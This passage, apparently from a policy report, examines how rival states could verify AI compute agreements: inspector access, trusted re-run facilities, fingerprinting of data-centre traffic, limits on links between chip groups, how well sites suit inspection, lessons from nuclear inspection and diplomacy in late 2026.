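| Network taps | Strongest versions not yet built | 2–5 years for secure processors attached to AI chips |
| Analogue sensors | Sensors exist, but the analysis has unsolved problems | 1–3 years for sensors; 1–5 years for re-running work |
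| Whistleblower programmes | Long used in other fields | Under 1 year |
| Interviews | Long used in arms control | Under 1 year |
| National intelligence | In use | Under 1 year |

Two years after these estimates, the 2026 papers still describe designs and tests on single chips, so the technical methods are probably years from use in an agreement between rivals.

In the meantime, giving inspectors more access can make up for missing technology. They could count a random sample of chips, install cameras and check everything that enters or leaves the building. With permission to read the code, they could also see what the chips were running. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this last step would take one to two years. The difficulty is mostly political, because a developer's code and weights may be among a government's most valuable secrets.

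### How code and weights could stay secret

One solution is a small data centre that both sides trust. The inspecting state supplies the computers and guards them against tampering. The inspected state controls the room around them, blocks outside communication and searches people as they leave. The developer then loads its model, data and training records, and the computers re-run parts of the work or test the model. Only a short answer, such as "pass" or "fail", leaves the room.

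This arrangement depends on both states believing that the chips contain no hidden functions. Scher and Thiergart estimate that building such a facility would take one to six years. A cruder alternative is to have inspectors live at the site, with little contact with home, until the secrets they have seen are out of date.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to check a site's traffic without the site having to hand it over. A device on the cables between a data centre and the outside world would compute a hash, or short fingerprint, of all the data that passes. Anyone with the data can recompute the hash, but nobody can practically work backwards from the hash to the data.

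The inspector would receive only the hashes, while the operator kept the original data. Later, the inspector would choose some hashes at random, and the operator would have to produce the matching data inside a secure facility and show that the declared work generated it. Optical splitters would let the operator see every signal sent to the inspector, so neither side would need to trust the other's processors.

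Random checks can be powerful even if the traffic is enormous:

chance of finding a false record = 1 − (1 − share of false records)^(number of checks)

If one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 checks give a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. This chance does not depend on the total number of records.

Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The device would make it harder to smuggle out the results of secret work, but it would not detect the work itself. Someone would still have to make sure that no other cable, radio or disk carried data out of the building. Re-running AI work can also give slightly different answers each time, and an operator could hide information in those differences.

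Publishing the details of verification systems helps both sides trust them, but *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that research on verification could also guide evaders. Governments may want to publish the basic design and keep some of the tests secret.

### Limiting the connections between chips

Inspectors could avoid reading code if the data centre's network made a large training run impractical. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing the data centre into groups of 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections would be enough for answering written questions but not for a large training run.

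Limiting how fast data can move in and out of a group of chips could slow training while still letting the chips process text for users. One calculation used figures for Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights. In ordinary training, a group of 128 H100s would need to send and receive about 131 gigabytes per second. To process text for users, it would need at most 85 kilobytes per second, about 1.5 million times less. Methods such as DiLoCo reduce the data rate that training needs, but even a 10,000-fold reduction would leave it at 13 megabytes per second. A limit of 125 kilobytes per second would slow even this training about a hundredfold and still be enough for processing text.

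Inspectors could check this limit by looking at cables and cameras, and most of the equipment they would need already exists. The limit would hamper operators, because the slow connections might not be able to carry images and video. Loading Llama would take 75 days, so operators would need supervised periods at full speed. The limit would also do little to stop the computing in a project that mainly used existing models to generate training data for a new one.

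### Which sites would suit inspectors?

Scher and Thiergart favour putting chips in fewer countries and fewer buildings, although the chips' owners and users could remain spread around the world. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only one calls for moving chips into monitored facilities.

Scher and Thiergart also recommend that AI data centres contain no other kind of computing. Inspectors learn less from power readings if a site also runs ordinary servers, and they could not shut down the AI chips at the main switch without stopping everything else. Scher and Thiergart also advise against making AI data centres part of sensitive military facilities, where inspectors might see things unrelated to AI. They think governments could carry out both recommendations in one to two years.

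| Programme | Few, large sites? | Apart from military facilities? | Apart from other computing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's hubs | Partly; over 80% of AI compute is in eight regions, but in many buildings | No public breakdown | Not always |
| Stargate UAE | Yes, unless later phases go elsewhere | Near an air base, but a separate site | Planned as an AI campus |
| EU gigafactories | Yes, up to seven, though each may have several sites | Probably; companies propose the locations | Mostly; the contracts are for AI computing |
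| US Army leases | Possibly 11 bases | No | Unclear; the Army will use a share |
| Large private US campuses | Yes | Generally | Generally |

Verification most clearly fails at the sites leased on Army land, because inspectors would have to enter a base and some of the chips they wanted to examine would be running weapons or planning software. The government could fence off the civilian part and give it a separate entrance and power meter, but it would have to do so before construction. Any agreement would also need a rule on whether the Army's chips counted towards American limits.

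China's concentration of compute in hubs would reduce the distance inspectors travel more than the number of buildings they have to inspect. Only part of Huawei's Horinger campus is for AI, so inspectors would want a separate power reading for each zone. The Pengcheng platform could help them choose busy sites to visit.

In the UAE, inspectors could manage dispersal if it meant ten large sites instead of one. The plan to put facilities with military data inside mountains is a bigger obstacle because the government would have a good reason to refuse entry, though it could keep those facilities small and separate from the ones that train commercial models. Saudi Arabia has too few advanced chips for a useful test, but its proposed data embassies could mean that inspectors also need another government's permission.

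In theory, the EU's gigafactories fit the conditions best. They will have public contracts, European operators and logs that stay in the EU, and inspectors could examine most of the buildings during construction. But they will hold only a small part of the world's compute, and the United States and China would have little reason to start there if they made an agreement.

### Foreign chips, foreign tenants and neutral hosts

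American inspectors would trust security features designed by Nvidia more than those designed by Huawei, so China's move to domestic chips makes it harder for the United States to rely on reports generated by the chips themselves. China, however, might fear that Nvidia's features contained hidden functions.

Re-running the work is also more complicated, because the trusted data centre would need some Huawei chips or developers would have to convert their code to run on other hardware. An expert interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warned that imitating one AI chip in software on another machine could take about 10,000 times as much computing. Taps and sensors depend less on who made the chips.

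When a data centre has a foreign tenant, more parties have to agree to an inspection. Suppose Chinese inspectors wanted to check an OpenAI training run at Stargate UAE. The UAE would have to let them into the country and the building, the American operator would have to accept their equipment, and OpenAI would have to provide its code and records. The US government could order both companies to cooperate or forbid them from doing so. If American inspectors wanted to check Huawei's Horinger campus, the Chinese government would make nearly all the decisions.

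More parties can also make cheating harder. An operator from another country may hold records that the tenant's government cannot easily change. Baker and his co-authors suggest requiring cloud providers and host states to report violations, so that failing to report one would be evidence of their involvement. Such reporting would be most convincing where the operator, tenant and host had different interests, and least where one government controlled all three.

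A neutral country could host the trusted data centre used for re-running work. Neither rival would have to send its secrets to the other's territory, but both would have to trust the host not to seize or copy them. The UAE, which hosts American troops and depends on the United States for chips, would be an awkward choice for China. Both sides might more easily accept inspectors from neutral countries, but a new international body would take longer to set up and would lack the large powers' intelligence services.

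### What nuclear inspections can and cannot teach

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites and refers apparent violations mainly to the UN Security Council. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other directly. They told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, which suggests that rivals can declare their AI data centres even if the locations would help an attacker.

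Several nuclear inspection practices would work at data centres. IAEA inspectors use tamper-evident cameras and check a plant's design during construction for hidden rooms and pipes. Under the START arms-control treaty, inspectors continuously monitored the perimeter and gates of some facilities. The same checks could detect AI chips entering or leaving a declared campus. Design checks would be easiest at unfinished sites, including the gigafactories and the later phases in Abu Dhabi.

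The comparison between chips and nuclear material fails when inspectors need to know how either was used. They can measure enrichment from a uranium sample, but a chip normally keeps no lasting physical trace of the jobs it has run. The same chip can also answer customers' questions and train a forbidden model on the same day. Once the model is trained, the developer can copy it in minutes, which is impossible with plutonium.

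The amount of computing needed to reach a given AI capability also keeps falling. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 two years later. The amount of material needed for a nuclear bomb changes far more slowly. An AI agreement would therefore have to lower its thresholds regularly, and each reduction would bring in more sites and companies.

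### Diplomacy in late 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

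Site inspections would be a poor way to check that promise. A military system can run on a few chips, and an inspector who counted them would not learn whether an officer had approved a strike. The two governments might be able to discuss inspections in a regular AI dialogue. They announced the dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents after an earlier summit, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

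Six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The call promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that it sets no deadlines or common risk limits. Outside testers could examine a model without learning where the developer trained it.

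UN Secretary-General António Guterres went further on 23 November by calling for a global framework within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). As reported, his proposal, the Paris Call and the statements from Shenzhen all lack provisions for declaring or inspecting data centres, though governments could add inspections to the oversight Guterres proposed.

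Governments may first practise verification when enforcing export controls. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes remote video inspections and live walkthroughs in which an auditor tells the person holding the camera where to go, and suggests they could later support an international agreement. American officials could try them at sites in the UAE or Malaysia without waiting for a treaty. China would have little reason to trust the results unless its own inspectors, or neutral ones, could also direct the camera.
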